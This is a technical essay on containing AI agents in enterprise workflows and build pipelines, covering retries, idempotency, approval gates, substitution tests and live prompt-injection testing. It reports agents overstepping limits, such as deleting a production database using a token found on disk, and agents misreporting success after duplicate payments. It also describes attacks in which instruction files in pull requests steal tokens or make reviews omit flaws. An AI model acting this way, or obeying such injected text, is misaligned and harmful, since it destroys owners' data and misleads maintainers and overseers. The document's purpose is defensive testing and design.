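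Reviewers can do more if automatic checks handle the routine work and leave them fewer, smaller patches. The review page should start with what the checks found, including any test that did not run and any new library, and end with the agent's own summary. A reviewer who approves 2,000 lines in ten minutes has checked almost nothing, so reviewers need to be free to reject a patch just because it is too long to understand. The agent can easily split it into smaller ones.

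## Running agents inside enterprise workflows

A reviewer can reject a bad patch before it affects anyone, but an agent's action in payments, customer records or cloud operations may take effect immediately and be irreversible. A company therefore also has to control how many times each step runs, how long it takes and whether someone can reverse it.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a single call to the hosting company Railway removed the database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

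Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated deleting a database as a reasonable step, though nobody had told it to. It found an access token on the user's machine that covered everything in the account. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its programming interface (API) deleted immediately. Railway recovered all the data. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours.

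A token limited to a test environment would have prevented the deletion, while the 48-hour delay would only have made it easy to reverse. The delay also helps with unforeseen mistakes, because it works regardless of why the agent made the call.

Other cases have less evidence behind them. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault") that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data-security products. The count gives no failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

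### The agent as one step

A workflow engine is a program that runs business steps in a set order and keeps track of their progress. Instead of letting an agent run the whole process, a company can have the engine call it for one step. For invoices, this might work as follows:

1. The engine saves the incoming invoice and gives it an ID.
2. The agent reads the invoice and returns the supplier, order number and amount in a fixed format.
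3. A script compares these with the purchase order and the delivery record.
4. If they disagree, the invoice goes to a clerk.
5. If they agree, a script looks up the supplier's bank account in the company's own records, never on the invoice.
6. Another script sends the payment.

The agent has no payment credential, so an instruction hidden in an invoice cannot make it send money. The instruction can still make the agent return a false amount, which the third step has to catch.

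*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that loops, branches and error handling belong in ordinary code because they have to run exactly as specified, while the model should handle steps that need judgment. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) adds that when a model controls the workflow, small variations in its output can change the sequence of steps, which makes costs hard to predict.

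Some tasks need an agent that chooses its own actions, but an engine can still check each action before carrying it out. In *R-LAM* (2026), a design for scientific workflows, the engine checks each proposed action's structure and preconditions.

### What replay guarantees

In durable execution, the engine records the result of every completed step so that a workflow can continue after a crash. Temporal, one such engine, separates workflow code, which sets the order of steps, from activities, which interact with external systems. After a crash, Temporal reruns the workflow code from the beginning. When the code requests an activity that has already finished, Temporal supplies the recorded result instead of rerunning the activity.

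This works only if the code requests the same steps in the same order each time. Suppose the code checks the computer's clock, then makes a payment immediately if it is before noon and otherwise waits until morning. If it started the payment at 11:50 and replays at 13:00, it will request a wait where the history shows a payment, and the workflow will fail with an error. Temporal therefore tells developers to put model calls in activities. Mistral AI's workflow product has the same determinism rule. The rule covers only the workflow code, so an agent can still take a different path on each new run (Temporal, 2025).

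Replay guarantees the same recorded answer, even if it is wrong. If the agent reads €1,200 as €12,000 and the server then crashes, the workflow will get €12,000 again after every restart. That consistency is still useful, since a fresh reading might give a different amount from the one a manager had already approved.

An agent's misreading of an invoice can persist even after a developer improves the prompt. Temporal matches a finished activity by its type and ID and does not compare its inputs, so workflows that have already passed the reading step keep their old answers. The company has to reread those invoices deliberately.

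The problem is harder when a model also writes and repairs the workflow code, as *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (Jiang, Pan and Wu, 2026) explains. A repaired script may pay again for calls that succeeded, or reuse a result that the repair was meant to replace. The paper's system identifies each call by its place in the code, its parallel branch and its loop count. It rejects any new script that alters a finished call, and uses a hash of the inputs to stop the run if they have changed. In a live test with six parallel image requests, a repaired workflow made 7 paid calls instead of 12. The system also rejects some harmless repairs, such as moving a finished call into a helper function.

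### Retries that repeat a payment

Suppose the bank pays an invoice, but the company's server crashes before it can report the payment to Temporal. Temporal has no record of success, so it runs the payment activity again. Temporal's *Activity Definition* warns that this can charge a customer twice. AWS offers a setting that runs a step at most once per attempt, but a retry still runs it again. Turning off retries as well prevents the repeat but may leave the invoice unpaid.

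The usual solution is an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended payment. If the bank's software receives the same key twice, it does not pay again. The bank has to enforce this, and the company has to choose a key that stays the same whenever the intention is the same:

- Temporal suggests combining the IDs of the workflow run and the activity. The key survives retries, but someone who starts a second run for the same invoice gets a new key. A Temporal sample avoids this by using the payment's own ID for the workflow and rejecting duplicate starts.
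- *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent, the action, its content and a time interval. A retry in the next interval would get a new key, and so would one in which the model had reworded the content.
- A key based on the invoice number fails if the agent misreads that number. The ID that the engine assigned on arrival is safer, though it does not detect a supplier sending the same invoice twice.

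*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests whether agents can avoid duplicate actions by checking before they retry. It covers 25,930 runs with nine models and simulated services such as billing and email. When a request had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, leading models looked up the result and repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still in progress, the lookup found nothing, and they repeated the action in 56% of runs.

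After a payment request times out, an agent cannot determine through better reasoning whether the request was lost or is only delayed. Suppose a delayed request takes effect after time δ, and the records take time λ to show a new payment. Until δ + λ has passed, the two cases look identical. An agent that always completes the task within time T has to retry when the request was lost. If δ > T + λ, it will also retry when the request is only delayed, and both payments will go through. Waiting before retrying prevents the duplicate only if the service guarantees a maximum delay.

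When every service accepted idempotency keys, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on a retry, so ordinary code should generate the key. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs with duplicates, so a company should check for double payments in the bank's records rather than in the agent's report.

### Slow agents, shared limits and cost

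An agent can also disrupt a workflow without giving a wrong answer. Because each model call usually includes the whole exchange so far, a loop becomes expensive quickly. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, n steps require

2,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

input tokens. Ten steps need 110,000 tokens, and a hundred need 10.1 million, about 92 times as many. Retries multiply too. If the model's client software, the agent program and the workflow engine each try three times, one failing request can become 27. Temporal advises developers to leave retries to the engine.

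These measures contain such problems, with illustrative limits for the invoice agent:

| Problem | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hangs or loops | A timeout that the engine enforces | 60 seconds per attempt, two attempts |
| Costs run away | A budget that software checks before each model call | 20,000 tokens per invoice, plus a daily total |
| The agent uses up a shared request limit | A separate quota | At most 20% of the accounting system's requests |
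| A retry repeats a payment | An idempotency key from the workflow | The ID assigned on arrival |
| The model is unavailable | A default path without the agent | A queue for clerks |

The limits have to be outside the agent's control. On Jiang and colleagues' platform, each job comes with fixed permissions, a token budget and a limit on parallel work, and a broker outside the agent's container authorises every call. Timeouts also need to be longer than the model's normal response time on a busy day, or they will cause retries that add to the load.

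The default path resembles the fallback controller in a Simplex design, and the company has to check that this path can handle the workload. Clerks need 50 hours to process 1,000 invoices at three minutes each, so a company with two clerks should start with the most urgent invoices.

Separate workflows can also conflict over the same money. Suppose two invoices for €60,000 each arrive against a budget of €100,000. Each passes a budget check on its own, but together they exceed the budget. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026), a review of telecom networks, describes the same problem among automated controllers, whose decisions can each be acceptable alone but conflict because they affect shared resources. Reserving the money during the check prevents the conflict. Temporal's sample payment workflow does this by blocking the amount first and releasing it if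 the transfer fails.

### Twenty misread invoices a day

Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a day and the agent misreads 2% of them, or 20. Matching against purchase orders catches 90% of the errors, which leaves two wrong payments a day.

This assumes that matching catches the agent's errors as well as it catches others, which may not be true. If the agent can look up the purchase order while it reads, it may copy the amount from there whenever a scan is unclear. The matching step would then compare the order with itself. Matching would also miss an error if another agent had created the order from the supplier's quotation and both agents had read "1.200", which means twelve hundred in much of Europe, as 1.2.

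Let s be the share of misreadings that matching cannot detect for such reasons. The number of wrong payments a day is then

20 × [s + 0.1 × (1 − s)]

| Share that matching cannot detect | Wrong payments a day |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 |
| 25% | 6.5 |
| 50% | 11 |
| 100% | 20 |

A second model that catches 90% of the remaining errors would reduce wrong payments from two a day to 0.2, but if it misreads the same invoices as the first model, there will still be two a day.

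Errors may also come in bursts. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes for nine days, then misreads 200 invoices on the tenth because a large supplier has changed its layout. The average is still 20 a day. But on that day 180 invoices go to the clerks, who may start approving them without much care, and 20 wrong payments go out.

### Several model judgments before a change

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that several models approve an agent's change to cloud infrastructure before it takes effect. The agent submits the exact change, the conditions that must hold afterwards and a record of the evidence it used. Software scores the possible harm and chooses two, four or seven validators. The validators are language models from different families with different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. They can read selected data but cannot change anything.

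The basic harm score is

max(B × P, γI, λD)

where B is the share of systems affected, P the level of privilege required, I how irreversible the change is, and D how sensitive the data is. The weights γ and λ lie between 0 and 1. Taking the maximum stops a low value from hiding a high one. Deleting one small backup may affect few systems, but if I is 0.9 and γ is 1, the score is at least 0.9. Missing evidence raises the score further.

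A proposed change goes ahead if the weighted approvals reach a threshold and no critical reviewer rejects it with high confidence. A separate gate verifies the signed votes and makes the change. Each vote applies to one version of the affected resources, so an approval expires if those resources change in the meantime.

He and Yu tested the design on 500 synthetic scenarios. The main results come from running 120 unsafe and 250 safe scenarios, none of them used for calibration, five times each.

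| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model checks its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 runs. Median delays ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, which is acceptable for a database migration. The copies of one model did no better than a single model checking itself, as one would expect if the copies all make the same mistakes.

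However, that comparison overstates the benefit of diversity. The copies all used a compact model, whereas the full system could also use two frontier models, so some of the improvement may come from stronger validators. The roles also fit the test closely. For example, one validator specialises in backups, and deleting the only backup is one of the test's standard hazards. Unsafe approvals rose to 14.8% with generic roles, and real changes will include hazards that nobody has written a role for.

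When He and Yu also simulated validators whose failures were fully correlated, unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%. All the validators read the same record from the proposing agent, so stale or tampered evidence could mislead them all at once.

In practice, the gate would probably reject more safe changes than unsafe ones. If 100 of 10,000 changes are unsafe, it should stop nearly all of those, along with about 307 safe ones. Only about a quarter of its rejections would be correct, and staff might get used to overriding them. An agent could also bypass the gate. If it found a powerful token on disk, as the one at PocketOS did, it could call the hosting company directly.

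### A rules engine and a validated solver

GURU, a system from Grosvenor and colleagues, leaves the final decision to conventional software. In its airflow simulations, learned agents propose the grid around an aircraft and the solver's settings. A rules engine checks units, ranges and preconditions, and can block a proposal even when the model's confidence is high. An established solver then runs the simulation and determines whether it converged, meaning the results settled. In one case, a learned predictor gave a 90% chance of success, but the simulation diverged when the solver ran it.

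The share of simulations that converged rose from 0.75% to 74%, but this is weak evidence for the rules engine, because a new conventional grid generator raised the share to 39% and learned settings accounted for the rest. When the researchers removed only the rules from an older version, the share of the aircraft's surface with a fine enough grid fell from 98% to 85%. They have not repeated that test on the current system, and it measured grid quality rather than how many dangerous actions the rules blocked. For nuclear reactor control, the most hazardous application in the paper, the final safety gate is still a research target.

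Convergence also doesn't guarantee that a simulation is correct, since one with the wrong altitude can still converge. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong file or unit can make a workflow unsafe even when its model scores highly. Business decisions rarely have a check as strong as a physics solver. A purchase order can show that the company agreed to a price, but not that it was right to buy the goods.

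### Choosing between rules and model judgments

The fixed rules that He and Yu tested approved 34.7% of the unsafe changes, but better rules could approve fewer. The tested rules used only the structured request, not the evidence behind it. A script can count the remaining backups before it allows a deletion, and He and Yu's own sample contract includes a condition of this kind. Their results therefore seem to favour model judgments over the rules they tested, but do not establish the limit of what rules can do.

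A rule gives the same result every time for the same data, and no wording in an invoice can override it. Its errors are also repeatable, which makes them easier for both engineers and attackers to find. A model can flag opening a database to the whole internet as an odd response to a connection fault, even if nobody wrote a rule about it. But its error rate is estimated from past tests and may change when the provider updates the model.

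A company can use both rules and models by running the rules first and letting the models only add objections. A mistaken or manipulated model may miss a problem or cause a needless delay, but it cannot approve anything the rules forbid. For invoices, one rule might send any payment above €5,000 to a clerk, and another might stop automatic payments once they reach €200,000 in a day. Neither rule depends on the agent's accuracy, so the daily limit holds even when a new invoice layout causes both the agent and the matching step to make mistakes.

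## Testing whether the separation holds

The daily payment limit works only if the agent cannot raise it and has no other way to pay. A team can test claims like this by replacing the agent and checking whether the trusted steps behave differently. The idea comes from Rushby's Alternative Gold Standard, which lets avionics suppliers test a function while the other partitions are empty or hold stubs (simple stand-ins).

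### The substitution test

In the release pipeline, the company leaves the trusted steps as they are and replaces the patch agent. It saves one patch that has passed review, then runs the trusted steps on that patch under three conditions:

1. **No agent.** The agent's job does not run, and the patch comes from storage.
2. **Harmless stub.** A short script runs in the agent's place with the agent's permissions. It submits the saved patch and does nothing else.
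3. **Hostile stub.** A script submits the same patch and also misuses every permission it has. It writes to every folder it can reach, replaces cache entries, tries every credential it finds and uses up every quota.

The patch has to be the same each time because the agent is supposed to affect the build only through the patch. Any other effect is interference. The finished program should be identical in all three conditions, and every step should meet its deadline.

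The hostile stub serves the same purpose as an interference generator on a multicore chip. The team can write it from the list of everything the agent can change or use up. The stub should act before, during and after the trusted steps, because an overwritten file may matter only between build and signing. The test needs a copy of the project with production settings and dummy credentials, but no language model. The stub behaves like an agent that an attacker fully controls, so the result does not depend on how well any model resists prompt injection.

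| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Two runs without the agent give different programs | The build is not reproducible, so the test cannot yet detect interference |
| The harmless stub changes the program | The agent's job affects the build just by running, perhaps through a shared folder |
| Only the hostile stub changes the program | One of the agent's permissions reaches the build |
| The program is the same but late | The agent can use up machines or requests that the build needs |
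| The program is the same and on time in every run | None of the stub's actions interfered |

Testing deadlines requires deciding how much delay is acceptable. Suppose a security fix must go out within 30 minutes, and the trusted steps take 18 minutes without the agent and 26 with the hostile stub. Rushby's slides *Partitioning and Protection* define a component as strictly protected from another if nothing the other does affects its operation, and safely protected if nothing the other does affects its safety properties. If the 30-minute limit is the property that matters, the release is safely but not strictly protected.

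The run without the agent must start with clean caches. Otherwise, it may restore a library that an earlier agent altered, and the programs will match because both contain the same bad code. The team should also open a channel on purpose, for example by letting the stub write to the build's cache, and confirm that the test detects it.

### Why the build must be reproducible

The comparison works only if the build produces the same program twice when nothing relevant has changed. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the specified files. People check this by comparing cryptographic hashes. The company should compare the programs before signing them, because some signatures include the time or a random number.

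Most projects would at first fail a test that requires two builds to match. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) sampled 2,000 GitHub projects that contained a Dockerfile, a recipe for packaging a program with everything it needs. Only 1,123 could be built, and Solarin built each of those twice. The two builds were identical for 30 projects (2.7%). Another 209 (18.6%) matched after Solarin fixed the timestamps that build tools insert, and 884 (78.7%) still differed. Among the differing packages that Solarin examined, 43% had different system logs, 37% had different caches or databases, and 20% had different compiled files. Differences in compiled files are the most worrying because an agent's unapproved code would appear there.

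Much higher reproducibility rates are possible. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) found that 69% to 91% of packages in the Nix collection were reproducible from 2017 to 2023. About 15% of the failures came from build dates embedded in the output. Developers can remove many differences between builds by setting a fixed date, pinning exact versions and deleting logs and caches from the finished package.

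If some differences remain, the team can remove the harmless ones and compare the programs again. *No Snake Oil* (2026) mentions two tools for this. Diffoscope shows in detail how two builds differ, and strip-nondeterminism removes known sources of variation. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) found that rewriting files in a standard form made about 27% of unreproducible Java files match. A rewrite could also hide a meaningful difference, and the study does not settle which rewrites are safe, so a team should decide what to ignore before it sees the results.

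### Live attacks with GitInject

The hostile stub shows what an agent could do with its permissions, but not whether an outsider could get a real agent to do it. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test this on GitHub itself. For each run, it creates a temporary project, installs a real workflow, and opens a pull request or issue containing the attack. When the workflow finishes, GitInject inspects the result and deletes the project. The attacker in these tests is an outsider who cannot change the main version of the code.

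If an attack leaves a trace, such as a token in a public comment, an ordinary script looks for it, so the injected text cannot influence the verdict. A language model judged the reviews that missed a flaw, and the researchers checked each verdict.

The researchers tried eleven named attacks on five workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applies to every workflow, so they counted 23 scenarios. They ran each attack five times per model and counted a scenario as confirmed if the attack worked on at least one model.

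| Aim of the attack | Confirmed scenarios |
|---|---|
| Steal credentials | 5 of 10 |
| Make a review miss a flaw | 5 of 6 |
| List the owner's private projects | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the owner's model bill | 4 of 4 |

Every provider had at least one serious flaw in the tested set-ups. The most important cause was the instruction-file channel. The checkout step copies the outsider's proposed version of the project onto the runner, and the agent's software loads any instruction file in it before the review starts. The outsider can therefore supply the rules for reviewing their own contribution before anyone has accepted it.

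Paired tests support this explanation. The researchers put equivalent requests in the text of a pull request and in an instruction file. Six of the nine models resisted every theft, snooping and review attack through pull requests or issues, but only two, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both instruction-file attacks. In one pair, Claude reported a security flaw when there was no instruction file but omitted it when a file narrowed the review's scope. The wording mattered little. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, all ten paraphrases of each attack worked through the instruction file and failed through the pull request text.

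The two instruction-file attacks also worked in all five runs on GitLab and Hugging Face. Stealing a token through the pull request text also worked every time on Hugging Face but failed on the other two platforms. A good result on one platform is therefore weak evidence about another.

The Gemini tests used a riskier set-up than Google's own example, because the researchers changed the trigger to give outsiders' pull requests access to the project's secrets. Google documents that option with a warning. In all the tests, the researchers also assumed that the agent starts without a maintainer's approval. They reported the flaws to the companies before publishing, so the companies may have fixed some of them.

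### Simulated and live results

Live tests are slow, so it would help if simulators gave the same results. Isbarov and colleagues adapted ten attack tasks for AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, three benchmarks that use simulated tools. Combining the tasks with five models and two kinds of job gave 100 cases. They could compare 69 of these, which they call attack channels, across all three simulators and GitHub. On GitHub, 14 attacks succeeded and 55 failed.

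| Simulator | Live successes it missed | Live failures it predicted would succeed | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The agreement figures are misleading. Someone who predicted that every attack would fail would also be right 79.7% of the time.

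The simulators missed attacks because they have no real runner. On GitHub, the checkout step leaves an access token in a settings file, but a command that looks for the token on a simulated machine finds nothing. AgentDojo raised false alarms because it does not enforce the sandbox and network rules that stop some attacks on GitHub.

These miss rates should not carry over to other kinds of task. Six of the ten tasks relied on things that exist only on a real runner, and the researchers note that these benchmarks were not designed for pipelines. The 69 cases are also not fully independent, because they come from only ten tasks.

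In its multicore guidance, the FAA prefers tests on the real chip in its final configuration. For a pipeline, the final configuration includes the account an attacker would use. One of the GitInject attacks worked in all five runs from the project owner's account, but the workflow never started from an outsider's account because GitHub leaves a required field empty for outside contributions.

Simulation is still useful for developing attacks. The researchers reconstructed the prompt and called the model directly, which let them test an attempt in under five seconds, compared with 60 to 120 seconds for a live run. They then confirmed promising attacks on GitHub.

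### What the countermeasures cost

Isbarov and colleagues also tested defences against the nine attacks that use pull requests and checked whether the agent could still do five ordinary review tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Keep the access token out of the workspace | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
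| Delete Markdown files before the agent runs | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Token, tool and Markdown defences together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Those three plus trusted authors only | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

Keeping the token out of the workspace takes one line of settings and had no drawbacks in these tests, so every project should do it. It does not protect other credentials, such as the key for the model. Restricting tools stopped the thefts that relied on commands, but not the misleading reviews, because an agent can leave something out of a review without running a command.

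Deleting Markdown files removes the instruction files that the researchers tested, but it also removes legitimate documentation. Agents are also starting to load settings from other file types, so a list of files to delete may be out of date after the next release. A company could instead load instruction files only from the approved main version, as it does with its tests, though the GitInject experiments did not include this setup.

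The trusted-author rule blocked all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders. It refuses to serve outsiders at all, which is a loss for an open-source project, and it would not help if someone took over a trusted account. All nine attacks still worked when the agent was prevented from merging. That restriction limits the damage, but a maintainer who relies on the agent's review would still receive a misleading one.

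### How much repeated runs show

On GitHub, each attack either worked in all five runs against a given model or in none. Five clean runs are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose the separation fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

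p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that failed 45% of the time would still pass five runs in a row about once in twenty tries. Isbarov and colleagues give 43.4% instead of 45% because they use a slightly different method.

Above about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and the same question applies to a pipeline test that checks the finished program but not the cache.

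Doing 300 live runs one after another takes five to ten hours at 60 to 120 seconds each. If one of them fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

A test is worth repeating only if its result can vary between runs. Running the same attack 300 times measures how one model responds to one text. A deterministic gate gives the same answer each time, so 300 different inputs would reveal much more about the gate than 300 repeats of one input. In the substitution test, repeats mainly help catch timing-dependent problems.

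### Attackers who keep trying

These bounds do not hold against an attacker who adapts, because the attacker chooses the inputs and can learn from each failure. Persistence alone helps a great deal. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The company therefore needs about 300 clean runs to bound the rate at 1%, and at that rate an attacker needs about 300 attempts to get through.

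*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which real attackers usually cannot, so real success rates per attempt may be lower.

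Attack attempts are not always independent, and results vary with the set-up. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 recorded no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the 200 would almost always have succeeded, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others.

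Attackers who also learn from their failures do better still. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and their co-authors broke 12 published defences, most of which had let through almost no attacks in their original evaluations. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that agent defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones, although the researchers used a small model, Qwen3-4B.

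Checks in ordinary code have held up better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer for secrets before delivering it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Secrets are unusually easy to check for, however, because developers know exactly what must not get out, and no similar filter can recognise every harmful patch.

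A failed attack may only mean that the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, reports testing its defence with an automatic attack optimiser. The optimiser never received a signal it could use to improve, so the paper does not count its failure as evidence of robustness. A company should first confirm that its attack method works on an unprotected copy of the agent. Narisetty and colleagues propose giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence's rules. They also propose measuring how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes and how often it asks a person for approval, because a defence that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

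### A review checklist

Before relying on a separation, a reviewer should ask for this evidence:

- A current list of what the agent can change or use up, and another of what each trusted step depends on.
- Hashes of the finished program from all three conditions of the substitution test, with at least two matching runs without the agent.
- A rebuild by someone else on separate machines. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* treats any deviation between independent rebuilds as suspect, and the Apache Software Foundation requires reproducible builds from projects that build and sign releases in an automated pipeline.
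- The time each trusted step took while the hostile stub was using its full quotas.
- A log of everything the hostile stub tried, including the actions that the platform refused.
- Results of live attacks from an outsider's account, with the number of runs, the number of different attacks and the exact versions of the model and workflow.
- Evidence that the tests can detect a channel that someone opened on purpose.

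Several signs suggest that a separation has eroded since the last test:

- Builds that used to match no longer do, and someone has turned off the comparison or lengthened the list of ignored differences.
- The lists of permitted tools, websites and outputs keep growing, and nobody removes old entries.
- A trusted job has started using a file, cache or credential that the agent's job also uses.
- Staff routinely override the gate, or approve long patches within minutes.
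- The hostile stub has fewer permissions than the agent now has.

The FAA asks companies that activate another core or add software at Level A, B or C to reassess whether its multicore guidance applies. A pipeline needs a similar rule, with retests that match the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Live attacks and ordinary tasks |
| New tool, website or type of output | The lists, the substitution test with an extended hostile stub, and live attacks |
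| New permission or credential | The same, with a check of every other place where the credential works |
| New shared cache, folder or runner | The substitution test, including timing |
| New version of the agent's software | A check of which files it loads as instructions, then live attacks |
| Change to the gate, the tests or the pipeline definition | Everything that relied on the changed part |

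The stubs do not use the model, so a new model alone does not require a new substitution test. The team should still check the new model's first runs for unfamiliar actions and add them to the hostile stub.

Some changes happen outside the company. For example, a change in how GitHub deletes cache entries made the attack on Cline possible. A team should therefore also repeat the tests on a schedule, even when its own pipeline has not changed.
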